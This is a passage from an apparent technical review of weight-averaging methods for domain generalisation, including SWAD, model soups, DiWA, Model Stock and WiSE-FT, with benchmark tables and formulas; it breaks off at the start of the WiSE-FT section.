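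The reported 1.6-point lead over earlier methods is relative to 65.3%, a figure that combines the best earlier result on each dataset and that no single method achieved. The best single method in the comparison was CORAL, which aligns the features of the source domains. It averaged 64.5%, but its DomainNet figure comes from the shorter training. Adding SWAD to CORAL gave 67.3%, so the two methods are at least partly complementary.

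An ablation on PACS and VLCS separates the effect of capturing weights frequently from the effect of the averaging window. The fixed window in the table covers steps 4,000 to 5,000. These runs set aside some source data for an in-distribution test, so the scores are slightly lower than those above.

| Averaging window | Steps between captures | PACS | VLCS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 100 | 86.5 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
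| fixed | 1 | 86.6 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| start and end from validation loss | 100 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| start from validation loss, end at step 5,000 | 1 | 87.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| window with the best validation accuracy | 1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| start and end from validation loss (SWAD) | 1 | 87.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |

Capturing weights frequently added only 0.1 points with the fixed window but 0.8 with the adaptive one. The stopping rule made no difference on PACS but added 1.3 points on VLCS, the dataset where plain SWA scored below ERM. Choosing the window with the highest validation accuracy worked worse than the simple rule, probably because the choice overfitted the validation data. With three runs per setting and standard errors of up to 0.7 points, the smaller differences could be noise.

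Cha and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, without domain labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.5% with ERM to 76.9% with SWA and 77.0% with SWAD. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, it rose from 36.7% with ERM to 37.5% with SWA and 38.8% with SWAD. SWAD's gain on ImageNet-R was about four times its gain on ImageNet, although accuracy on ImageNet-R remained below 40%. On ImageNet-C, the corruption error fell from 57.6 with ERM to 56.8 with SWA and 55.7 with SWAD. The ERM score is far below a standard ResNet-50's mCE, so these may be plain error rates, which would not affect the ranking of the methods.

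### A simple moving average

In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed that SWAD's search for a window is largely unnecessary for fine-tuned networks. Their simple moving average starts at a fixed step $t_0$ and continues to the end of training:

$$\hat\theta_t = \begin{cases}\theta_t & \text{if } t \le t_0,\\[4pt] \dfrac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}\,\hat\theta_{t-1} + \dfrac{1}{t-t_0+1}\,\theta_t & \text{if } t > t_0.\end{cases}$$

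For $t > t_0$, this is the equally weighted mean of every set of weights from $\theta_{t_0}$ to $\theta_t$. Arpit and colleagues set $t_0$ to 100 in all their main experiments. They measured the averaged network's validation accuracy and kept the version that scored highest. SWAD instead measures validation loss on the current weights, and must do so two to six times as often as the standard protocol to locate its window.

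On DomainBed, the simple moving average scored 66.5%, against 64.0% for their own run of ERM and 66.9% for SWAD. All their networks had frozen BN. The gain was larger for networks with more extensive pretraining:

| Network | Pretraining images | ERM (%) | Simple moving average (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1.2 million | 64.0 | 66.5 | 2.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1 billion | 67.7 | 71.6 | 3.9 |
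| RegNetY-16GF | 3.6 billion | 70.6 | 75.6 | 5.0 |

The first two networks are about the same size, so size does not explain the difference between them. RegNetY-16GF has more than three times as many weights, which makes its extra gain harder to attribute to the data.

Arpit and colleagues varied when averaging began in runs of 10,000 steps on PACS and TerraIncognita. Target accuracy generally fell the later averaging began, although including the very first weights caused a slight dip. Capturing weights every 1, 10 or 100 steps made little difference, but an interval of 1,000 steps clearly reduced accuracy on TerraIncognita. These results are compatible with the SWAD ablation, because an interval of 100 steps yields about 100 captures in a run of 10,000 steps but only about ten in SWA's fixed window. In both studies, around ten captures seem to be too few.

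Starting the average early also keeps it closer to the pretrained weights. Suppose noiseless gradient descent takes 100 steps towards a minimum, and each step covers 10% of the remaining distance in a steep direction but only 0.1% in a shallow one. The final weights have covered almost all of the steep distance and 9.5% of the shallow one, while the average of the path has covered 90% and 4.8%. Averaging therefore halves the movement in the shallow direction, which the data constrains least, much as a penalty on distance from the starting point would. This is a form of regularisation, separate from the removal of jitter. Arpit and colleagues cite theory that links averaging in least-squares regression to Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty on large weights, but say that its relevance to domain generalisation needs more thorough investigation.

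Averaging also improves in-distribution accuracy. When Arpit and colleagues pooled all the domains and tested on held-out images from the same pool, the simple moving average raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome. The 6.5-point gain on OfficeHome is larger than the 4.0 points that averaging added on that dataset's unseen domains. Some of the benefit under distribution shift may therefore come from better ordinary generalisation.

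Results from Cha and colleagues suggest that this is not the whole explanation. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6%, almost matching SWAD's 97.7%. But on unseen domains CutMix scored 83.8%, below ERM's 85.3% and 3.3 points below SWAD's 87.1%.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping on source-domain validation data works only if source and target accuracy rise and fall together, and Arpit and colleagues found that they often do not. During an ordinary training run on TerraIncognita, validation accuracy was stable while accuracy at the unseen location swung widely. With averaged weights, both accuracies changed smoothly during training.

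They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the checkpoints have the same order under both quantities and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the four TerraIncognita locations, averaging raised the correlation between validation and target accuracy from 0.21 to 0.90, 0.12 to 0.83, 0.30 to 0.67 and 0.03 to 0.52. The next table gives the mean over the domains of each dataset.

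| Dataset | Current weights | Averaged weights | Domains where averaging raised the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3 of 4 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | 2 of 4 |
| OfficeHome | 0.35 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | 4 of 4 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |

The correlation rose in 19 of the 22 domains. It fell from 0.30 to 0.02 in the LabelMe domain of VLCS and from 0.09 to −0.38 in the photo domain of PACS, so higher validation accuracy tended to go with lower accuracy on photos.

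The correlation can be high simply because both accuracies climb steadily to the end of training. In that case it is 1 and validation picks the last checkpoint, which may be what happened on DomainNet. Even so, a practitioner who can't see the target data is less likely to pick a bad moment to stop.

The improvement applies only within a run. When Arpit and colleagues compared networks from separate runs with different random seeds and settings, validation accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy with or without averaging, so a practitioner with several trained networks still can't reliably tell which will do best on a new domain. Averaging makes the differences between runs smaller on average but does not remove them.

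### Exponential averages and learning-rate decay

Not every average along a run helps under shift. In the PACS experiment with CutMix, Cha and colleagues also tested an EMA, which raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6% to 97.0%. Its accuracy on unseen domains, 85.5%, was statistically indistinguishable from ERM's 85.3%. One possible reason is that an EMA gives early weights very little influence, whereas the simple moving average includes nearly all of them and worked best when started early. But the experiment used one dataset and three repetitions, and an EMA with slower decay might have done better.

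A larger study raises the question of whether averaging does anything that learning-rate decay does not. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms that includes translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. They compared an EMA and a rolling mean of recent checkpoints with a carefully tuned optimiser. The averaged networks reached the target scores in an average of 78% of the steps the tuned optimiser needed, which would cut training time for the whole suite from 636 GPU-hours to about 540. The best scores at the end of training improved only slightly, with the largest gain in translation.

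Ajroldi and colleagues found that the average of recent weights in a long run performed about as well as the end point of a shorter run with faster learning-rate decay. Averaging helped a great deal when the learning rate stayed high, but the averaged and unaveraged networks ended up almost the same when it fell to zero. But averaging could not fully replace decay. On nearly every task, a constant rate with averaging scored worse than a decaying rate, and combining decay and averaging did best.

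These tests were all in-distribution, but they matter for DomainBed, where the SWAD and moving-average networks trained at a constant learning rate of 0.00005. Part of the benefit of averaging there could come from removing noise that decaying the learning rate would also have removed. An ERM baseline with a decaying learning rate would show how large that part is, but the main comparisons do not include one.

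The best averaging window also differed, from about 1% of the training run on AlgoPerf to nearly the whole run on DomainBed. This is probably because the networks had different starting points. A network fine-tuned from ImageNet weights is already good after 100 steps, so including its early weights does little harm, whereas the early weights of a network trained from random weights are useless.

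The small learning rate also limits how much the averaged networks differ. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates*, trained two copies of a network for 15 steps, one at the usual rate of 0.00005 and the other at ten times that rate. On unseen data, the similarity between a copy's features and those of the starting network was 0.98 with the small rate and 0.59 with the large rate. For every 1,000 images on which a copy and the starting network agreed, they disagreed on about 7 others with the small rate and 28 with the large rate.

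According to Zhang and colleagues, however, simply raising the learning rate makes fine-tuning fail to converge, and averaging the weights afterwards doesn't fix the problem. They instead used a procedure called Lookahead, which takes a few fast steps from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i^k$ and then restarts from a point in between:

$$\theta_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i + \alpha\,\theta_i^k .$$

Unlike SWA's running mean, this mixture feeds back into training and keeps the weights from drifting away. Izmailov and colleagues averaged networks with 65% accuracy into one with 81.7%, which shows that averaging can correct for a good deal of jitter in the weights. But it cannot help if the weights are not moving around a good region.

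### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *PairCLIP-SWA*, tested averaging on a network that uses layer normalisation rather than BN. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, to detect faked photographs of faces. On one benchmark, the unaveraged network's validation accuracy varied by 5.34 points over the averaged epochs, while its validation loss more than doubled. The averaged weights were never worse than the current weights, and at one stage they were 5.99 points better.

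On a second benchmark, Nakib and colleagues checked whether validation accuracy was a good way to choose a network. The checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, 98.43%, scored only 88.85% on a separate set of 10,905 test images and rejected 21.1% of the genuine photographs. The final SWA average scored 94.76%, with less than half as many errors, even though it had ranked last on the validation data. A developer choosing by validation accuracy would therefore have discarded the better detector. This complicates the finding from DomainBed, where averaging made validation more reliable. The experiment also provides little evidence about the type of shift involved, because the test images came from the same benchmark and Nakib and colleagues did not vary the shift in a controlled way.

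Averaging can work poorly when a network combines several kinds of input. In *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied action recognition from video and sound on unseen domains. The joint network learned faster from video, and an EMA of its weights came to rely on video at the expense of sound. On a set of kitchen recordings, the joint network could do worse than a network with only one kind of input. Adding noise to the video sharply reduced accuracy.

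Wang and colleagues kept the EMA but used it as a teacher for the network being trained, and randomly switched off whichever input was ahead. With video and sound, their full method averaged 63.2% on the kitchen recordings, compared with 56.9% for ERM and 61.3% for the best earlier method. The method makes several changes at once, so the gain does not show how much averaging contributes. The problem they describe plausibly limits averaging in general, since the mean of many networks that rely on the same cue will rely on it too.

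Averaging along a run can also be combined with methods that change training. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) steers training towards a point balanced between the best weights for each source domain, and reports further gains from adding weight averaging. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that language models' test scores fluctuate between checkpoints, and proposes averaging 2 to 20 neighbouring checkpoints to steady them.

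The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from several studies that SWA networks lose less accuracy under domain shift than single checkpoints. It also points out that averaging along a run requires weights saved during training, but most public model repositories offer only the final ones.

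## Averaging several fine-tuned models

A developer without saved checkpoints may still have several networks to average, because fine-tuning usually involves a search over hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. The developer fine-tunes the same pretrained model many times, keeps the network with the best validation accuracy and discards the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of these networks instead. The result, called a model soup, needs no extra training if the search has already been done.

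### Uniform, greedy and learned soups

Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ be the weights from $k$ runs that all started from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. There are three ways to combine them:

- A uniform soup is the plain mean of all $k$ networks.
- A greedy soup starts with the network that has the highest validation accuracy. It then tries adding each of the others, from best to worst, and keeps a network only if the validation accuracy of the average does not fall.
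- A learned soup gives each network its own mixing weight and sets these weights by gradient descent. A variant learns separate mixing weights for each layer. Both need all $k$ networks in memory at once, which is difficult with large models.

A greedy soup cannot score below the best single network on the validation data, because it starts from that network. This guarantee does not hold on other data.

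In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet 72 times. They randomly varied the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and data augmentation, and set aside about 2% of the training images for validation. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 networks. The last column below is the mean accuracy over the five natural shifts.

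| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second best | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 networks | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup, networks tried from best to worst | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy soup, networks tried in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned soup, separate weights per layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |

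The uniform soup was 0.41 points less accurate than the best single network on ImageNet but 3.62 points more accurate under shift. The greedy soup was more accurate than that network on both, by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 under shift. Among the soups, higher ImageNet accuracy mostly went with lower accuracy under shift, probably because validation on ImageNet removes networks that look redundant or harmful there but would have helped on sketches or odd viewpoints. Averaging at all mattered much more under shift than the choice of recipe, since the soups differ by only 0.7 points and all of them beat the best single network by about 3 points or more.

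The networks in the top two rows differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift, so ImageNet accuracy reveals little about accuracy on the shifted sets. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy under shift ranged from 36.7% to 50.7% across 70 networks released from this search. The network that did best under shift scored only 78.1% on ImageNet, so a developer validating on ImageNet would have passed it over. The uniform soup beat that network on both measures without using any data from the shifted sets.

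Wortsman and colleagues also tested a much larger image transformer, ViT-G, pretrained on about three billion images. The greedy soup combined 14 of 58 fine-tuned networks, scored 90.94% on ImageNet and averaged 85.02% on the shifted sets. The single network with the best validation accuracy scored 90.72% and 84.38%. Even the network that did best on the shifted sets, which a developer could identify only with the test labels, averaged 84.68% on them.

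Each of these 14 networks was an exponential moving average of the weights along its run. Averages with a very long memory generally made the best single networks, but soups worked better when their members had a shorter memory. This is probably because averaging across runs already removes much of the jitter that a longer memory would remove.

The gains depend on the pretraining. They were smaller for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger labelled version of ImageNet, than for CLIP. Greedy soups of the language models BERT and T5 gained 0 to 1.4 points over the best single network on four text-classification tasks. The method fails without shared pretraining. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), soups of separately pretrained language models scored close to random on downstream tests, while soups made during continued pretraining slightly outperformed ensembles.

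### How different the networks should be

Let $u_m = \theta_m - \theta_0$ be the update that fine-tuning run $m$ made to the pretrained weights. The angle $\phi$ between two updates is given by

$$\cos\phi = \frac{u_1 \cdot u_2}{\lVert u_1\rVert\,\lVert u_2\rVert}.$$

Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of two fine-tuned networks and compared the resulting network's accuracy with the mean accuracy of the two. Averaging tended to help more when there was a wider angle between the two networks' weight changes from their shared pre-trained starting point. Varying the random seed, learning rate or data augmentation could produce wider angles.

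A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose each update is the sum of a part $s$ that all runs share and a private part $n_m$, and that the private parts are at right angles to $s$ and to each other. Averaging $M$ networks leaves $s$ unchanged and shrinks the private part to $1/\sqrt{M}$ of its length. If two updates have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, the shared and private parts both have length 0.71, and averaging cuts the private part to 0.5. If the angle is zero, the updates are identical and averaging does nothing. Averaging therefore removes more when the angle is wide, which helps if the private parts are mostly due to chance in the individual runs.

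Networks can also differ too much for averaging to work well. In the CLIP search, small learning rates produced networks so similar that averaging them helped little, and moderate rates worked best. At a high rate such as 0.0001, the networks were far from the pretrained weights, and an error barrier could separate them. These networks were also less accurate individually, so the greedy soup often excluded them, but a uniform soup includes every network. Wortsman and colleagues found that uniform soups beat the best single network on ImageNet only when every network in the soup was accurate. This happened, for example, in a search with 12 fine-tuned versions of ALIGN, another model pretrained on images and captions.

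Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about angles. They merged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 CLIP networks, using a method called Model Stock. Many merged networks were worse than the better of their two originals, both on ImageNet and under shift. Merging helped on both mainly when the angle between the two updates was small.

The two studies used different baselines. If two networks score 80% and 70% and the network made by averaging their weights scores 77%, averaging has gained 2 points over their mean score but lost 3 points against the better network. Poor alignment in this collection may also indicate that one of the networks came from a bad run. Model Stock moves the merged weights towards the pretrained model when the angle is wide, so its results do not show directly what plain averaging would do. The findings are compatible if averaging needs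 networks that differ, but only within the range that reasonable hyperparameters produce.

Alignment can still be useful for selecting networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started with the network that scored best on ImageNet and added any other whose update had a high enough average cosine similarity with the updates of those already in the soup. Their soup was about as accurate as a greedy soup, though they didn't test each addition on validation data.

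### Diverse weight averaging on DomainBed

Ramé and colleagues developed a nearly identical procedure for domain generalisation, called diverse weight averaging (DiWA). They reasoned, from a decomposition of the averaged network's error, that networks from separate runs would share fewer mistakes than snapshots from one run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a pretrained network and attach a classifier. Optionally, train only the classifier first, with the rest of the network fixed, which is called linear probing.
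2. Draw 20 hyperparameter configurations from a mild range, covering the learning rate, weight decay and dropout.
3. Fine-tune the whole network once with each configuration, always from the same starting weights, and keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run.
4. Average all 20 networks, or choose among them with the greedy rule.

The fine-tuning runs have to start from the same classifier as well as the same pretrained weights. When Ramé and colleagues gave each run a different random classifier, or drew hyperparameters from an extreme range, the averaged network could do worse than the individual networks. DomainBed keeps the batch-normalisation statistics fixed during fine-tuning, so they don't have to be recomputed for the averaged network.

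They also averaged 60 networks, the 20 runs from each of three random splits of the source data into training and validation sets. All rows below use linear probing and show percentage accuracy on unseen domains.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Average along one run, best of 20 runs | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
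| DiWA, greedy choice from 20 runs | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, all 60 runs | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

The 60-run average scored 68.0%, which Ramé and colleagues compare with 66.9% for SWAD, but SWAD started from a random classifier. The simple moving average along one run rose from 66.6% to 67.1% when it started from a linear probe instead of a random classifier, so the 0.9-point gap between 68.0% and 67.1% is a fairer estimate of DiWA's advantage. The 60-run figure also has no error bar, and because each division of the data sets aside different images, its networks together trained on more of the source data.

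With 20 runs the advantage is 0.5 points, and it comes from PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. Both methods required the same amount of training, because the single-run average in the table is the best of 20 runs. A developer who already plans to search over hyperparameters therefore gains the half point without extra training. If the developer already knows good settings, the gain would require 19 more runs, when averaging along a single run already captures most of the improvement over ERM.

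Bad runs can cancel the advantage of averaging several models. With a randomly initialised classifier, averaging the weights of all 20 runs uniformly scored 48.9% on TerraIncognita, below the 49.9% from averaging checkpoints along a single run. Averaging only greedily selected runs scored 50.5%.

Varying the training objective can make the networks more diverse. On the art domain of OfficeHome, an average of 20 networks trained with ERM scored 67.3%. Ramé and colleagues raised this to 68.4% by including networks trained with CORAL and with Inter-domain Mixup, which blends training examples.

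### Diversity from other tasks and data

The shared starting point limits how much the networks in a soup can differ. *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this condition by first fine-tuning copies of a pretrained network on different auxiliary datasets. It then replaces each copy's classifier with the same linear probe for the target task, fine-tunes every copy on that task, and averages the weights. For each target dataset in DomainBed, the other four served as auxiliary datasets. Of the 20 runs, four started from the network fine-tuned on each auxiliary dataset, and four started directly from the ImageNet weights.

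The uniform average scored 68.1%, against 67.6% for the ordinary 20-run soup. With 60 runs, the scores were 68.3% and 68.0%. Most of the gain came from PACS, where the score rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, and OfficeHome, where it rose from 72.1% to 73.1%. Both datasets share drawing styles with DomainNet. Some of the networks may therefore have been trained on sketches or clipart before the test on an "unseen" domain, and part of the improvement could come from this exposure rather than from diversity.

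Averaging after fine-tuning on the target task was important. Choosing the single best network after intermediate training scored 65.6% on average, no better than ordinary fine-tuning from a linear probe. This method did well on PACS but dropped to 46.7% on TerraIncognita, because none of the auxiliary tasks resembled camera-trap pictures. Fusing, an earlier method that averages the auxiliary networks before training on the target task, scored 65.8%. The ratatouille average scored 51.8% on TerraIncognita, so badly chosen auxiliary tasks harm it much less. Using source validation data to select the networks greedily lowered that score to 49.2%, another case where in-distribution selection harmed accuracy under shift.

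Ramé and colleagues also looked for conditions under which averaging such networks fails. For the auxiliary task, they used microscope images of cells, which are very unlike the photographs in ImageNet. Averaging still worked when the target task was OfficeHome, but failed when it was camera traps or tissue slides. They suggest that averaging works only if either the auxiliary task or the target task is close enough to the pretraining data. Averaging also failed on one domain of VLCS, even though no such unusual images were involved.

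The auxiliary data need not have labels. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) added an intermediate stage of self-supervised learning before fine-tuning. In this stage a network learns from images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. They trained networks on ImageNet with four self-supervised algorithms, fine-tuned each network four times with labels, and averaged all 16 fine-tuned networks. Accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C was 32.3%, compared with 30.9% for an ordinary soup, and accuracy on ImageNet was unchanged at 79.1%. The method matched ratatouille on ImageNet and on LAION-C, another set of corruptions, without auxiliary labels.

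Using unlabelled corrupted images in the intermediate stage helped much more, raising accuracy to 35.7% on ImageNet-C and to 29.5% on LAION-C, where the ordinary soup had scored 22.1%. These results are not comparable with those of domain generalisation, because the networks were adapted to a known target. Most of the gain came from the corrupted images themselves. Soups whose networks all shared one intermediate run on the same images scored 35.1% on ImageNet-C and 27.4% on LAION-C.

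Jain, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *DART*, average repeatedly during training. Their method, diversify-aggregate-repeat training, proceeds as follows:

1. Train one network on all the data for an initial period.
2. Make $M$ copies and train each for a few epochs on its own data. In domain generalisation, the copies receive different combinations of domains. For ordinary tests, each uses a different kind of augmentation.
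3. Average the copies' weights.
4. Restart every copy from the average and repeat until training ends.

Each copy trains on only $1/M$ of the data, so training all the copies for one epoch takes about as much computation as one ordinary epoch. The initial period brings the copies into the same low-loss region, and the repeated averaging stops them from drifting apart. The method can therefore train networks from random weights, whereas a soup needs a pretrained model.

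DART was motivated by results from specialist networks trained on CIFAR-100, each with one kind of augmentation. The best specialist scored 80.5% on unaltered test images, a single network trained on a mixture of the augmentations scored 81.4%, and an ensemble of three specialists scored 83.6%. DART is meant to give one network the benefit of specialists. Jain and colleagues report that it set a new record on DomainBed and that adding SWAD improved the result further.

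Another way around the limits on diversity is to average only a small part of the model. An adapter is a small network that adjusts the features of a larger, fixed one. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) trains several adapters with different hyperparameters and averages their outputs. It then stacks their weight matrices into one wider adapter that computes exactly the same average. Error barriers do not matter here, because the method never averages the weights of corresponding units. The combined adapter grows with the number of adapters in it, although it usually remains small next to the main model.

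### Soups from one or two networks

Most developers don't have the compute to fine-tune a large model dozens of times. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) tried to get a similar result from two runs. They fine-tuned CLIP 50 times, changing only the random seed, and found that in each layer the weight updates were almost equal in length and the angle between any two was almost the same. They treated the average of all 50 networks as the centre of the distribution and measured how accuracy changed as averages of fewer networks approached it.

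| Networks averaged | Distance from centre | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Model Stock estimates the centre from the angle between two updates, using the same picture of a shared part and private parts at right angles. If both updates have length $l$ and the angle between them is $\phi$, the shared part has squared length $l^2\cos\phi$, and the mean of the two updates has squared length $l^2(1+\cos\phi)/2$. The point closest to the centre on the line from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ to the mean of the two networks is then

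$$\theta_{\text{stock}} = t\,\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2} + (1-t)\,\theta_0, \qquad t = \frac{2\cos\phi}{1+\cos\phi}.$$

Each layer has its own $t$. At 60 degrees, $t$ is 2/3, so the pretrained weights contribute a third of the layer's merged weights. At 90 degrees, the updates have no direction in common, and the layer returns to its pretrained weights. The formula needs no validation data. In the main version, Jang and colleagues merge the two networks after every epoch and continue training from the result.

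With CLIP's text-based classifier as the starting point, ordinary fine-tuning scored 78.35% on ImageNet and 47.03% on the shifted sets. Model Stock scored 79.89% and 50.99% with two runs. A greedy soup of up to 48 networks scored 80.42% and 50.83%, and the uniform soup of all 48 scored 79.76% and 52.08%. Under shift, Model Stock therefore matched the greedy soup but scored below the uniform soup. With longer training and stronger augmentation, Model Stock reached 81.19% on ImageNet but only 48.69% under shift, about 2 points below the greedy soup from the 72-network search.

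Jang and colleagues conclude that closeness to the centre may matter more than varied hyperparameters. They averaged 20 seeds for each of two hyperparameter settings and found no benefit in interpolating between the two averages, but they report this only for ImageNet. Under shift, their average of 50 seeds scored 48.85%, while the uniform soup with varied hyperparameters scored 51.45%. This suggests that varied hyperparameters help under shift, although the comparison is rough because the training settings differed.

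Distance from the centre also fails to explain Model Stock's results under shift. When Jang and colleagues merged only once, after training, the merge of two networks lay 7.62 from the centre and scored 50.4% on the shifted sets. The merge of four lay closer, at 5.16, but scored 49.8%, and the average of 50 seeds scored lower still. Adding networks raises $t$, which reduces the pretrained model's share of the merge. The simplest reading is that the pretrained weights help under shift in ways beyond locating the centre.

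Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues went down to a single fine-tuned network. Their method, MonoSoup, uses a singular value decomposition to split each layer's update into a few strong directions and many weak ones. It multiplies the weak part by $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and the strong part by $1-\lambda_{\text{low}}$, where

$$\lambda_{\text{low}} = \rho + (1-\rho)\cos\alpha .$$

Here $\rho$ is the squared ratio of the strongest weak direction to the strongest direction overall, and $\cos^2\alpha$ is the weak part's share of the update's squared length. The weak directions therefore matter more when the update is spread widely. Removing them entirely lowered accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift, even when the remaining directions made up 95% of the update's squared length.

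For the CLIP network with the best ImageNet accuracy, MonoSoup raised accuracy under shift from 47.96% to 48.94% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. For the network that did worst under shift, it raised accuracy under shift from 36.71% to 42.78%. The uniform soup reached 51.4%, well above both. MonoSoup's two multipliers add up to 1, so neither can exceed 1 and the method always shortens the update. Some of its benefit may therefore come from moving back towards the pretrained model, although combining MonoSoup with such a move worked better than the move alone.

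Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, replace Model Stock's formula with a search. They start with two fine-tuned CLIP networks and their average. For each of the three, they test eight points on the line through it and the pretrained model, some nearer to the pretrained weights and some further away, and keep any improvement in validation accuracy. They then add the average of the three updated networks and repeat the search with steps 20 times smaller. The method evaluates 56 new candidates and requires no training.

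The table compares the methods on the same two networks. The last column is the mean over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch.

| Method | Source of validation images | ImageNet (%) | Three shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | none | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Average of the two networks | none | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
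| Barycentric search | ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |

With validation images from ImageNet, the search did worse than Model Stock on both measures. It beat Model Stock under shift only when it used labelled images from a shifted set, 20% of which Buades and Lisani set aside for this purpose. That is more information than domain generalisation or test-time adaptation allows. The gains carried over to the two shifted sets that the search had not used, but ImageNet accuracy was 2.5 to 8.4 points lower than with Model Stock. Buades and Lisani do not test whether the same labelled images would have been as useful for setting a single mixing weight between the pretrained model and the average of the two networks.

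## Interpolating between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version

Model Stock and MonoSoup both move fine-tuned weights partway back towards the pretrained model, and both gained accuracy under distribution shift. The simplest version averages the weights of one fine-tuned network with those of the pretrained network it came from. This requires a pretrained network that can already do the task, as CLIP can. CLIP encodes images with one network and text with another, and is trained to give an image and its caption similar encodings. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's encoding with those of captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples. The encoded captions act as the weights of a final linear layer, from which fine-tuning can start.

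### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14@336px, a large CLIP model, on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but mean accuracy on the five natural shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The size of this drop depends on training settings that barely affect ImageNet accuracy. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies that differed by 0.3 points and accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points.

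A scatter plot makes the trade-off visible. Each model is a point, with accuracy on the reference distribution (here ImageNet) on the horizontal axis and accuracy under shift on the vertical axis. Models trained only on ImageNet lie close to a single curve, $\beta$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that curve:

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big).$$

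The curve becomes a straight line if both axes use the logit scale, $\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, therefore fitted

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b,$$

and obtained $w=0.825$ and $b=-1.609$ for ImageNet. By this curve, a model with 86.2% on ImageNet should score about 48% under shift, so the fine-tuned CLIP model is about 21 points above it. The zero-shot model is about 39 points above it.

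A method can raise effective robustness by lowering accuracy on the reference distribution. Singh and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift compared with a reference model. They count a method as an improvement only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

### WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It fine-tunes the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ in the usual way to obtain $\theta_1$, and then uses the network with weights

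$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

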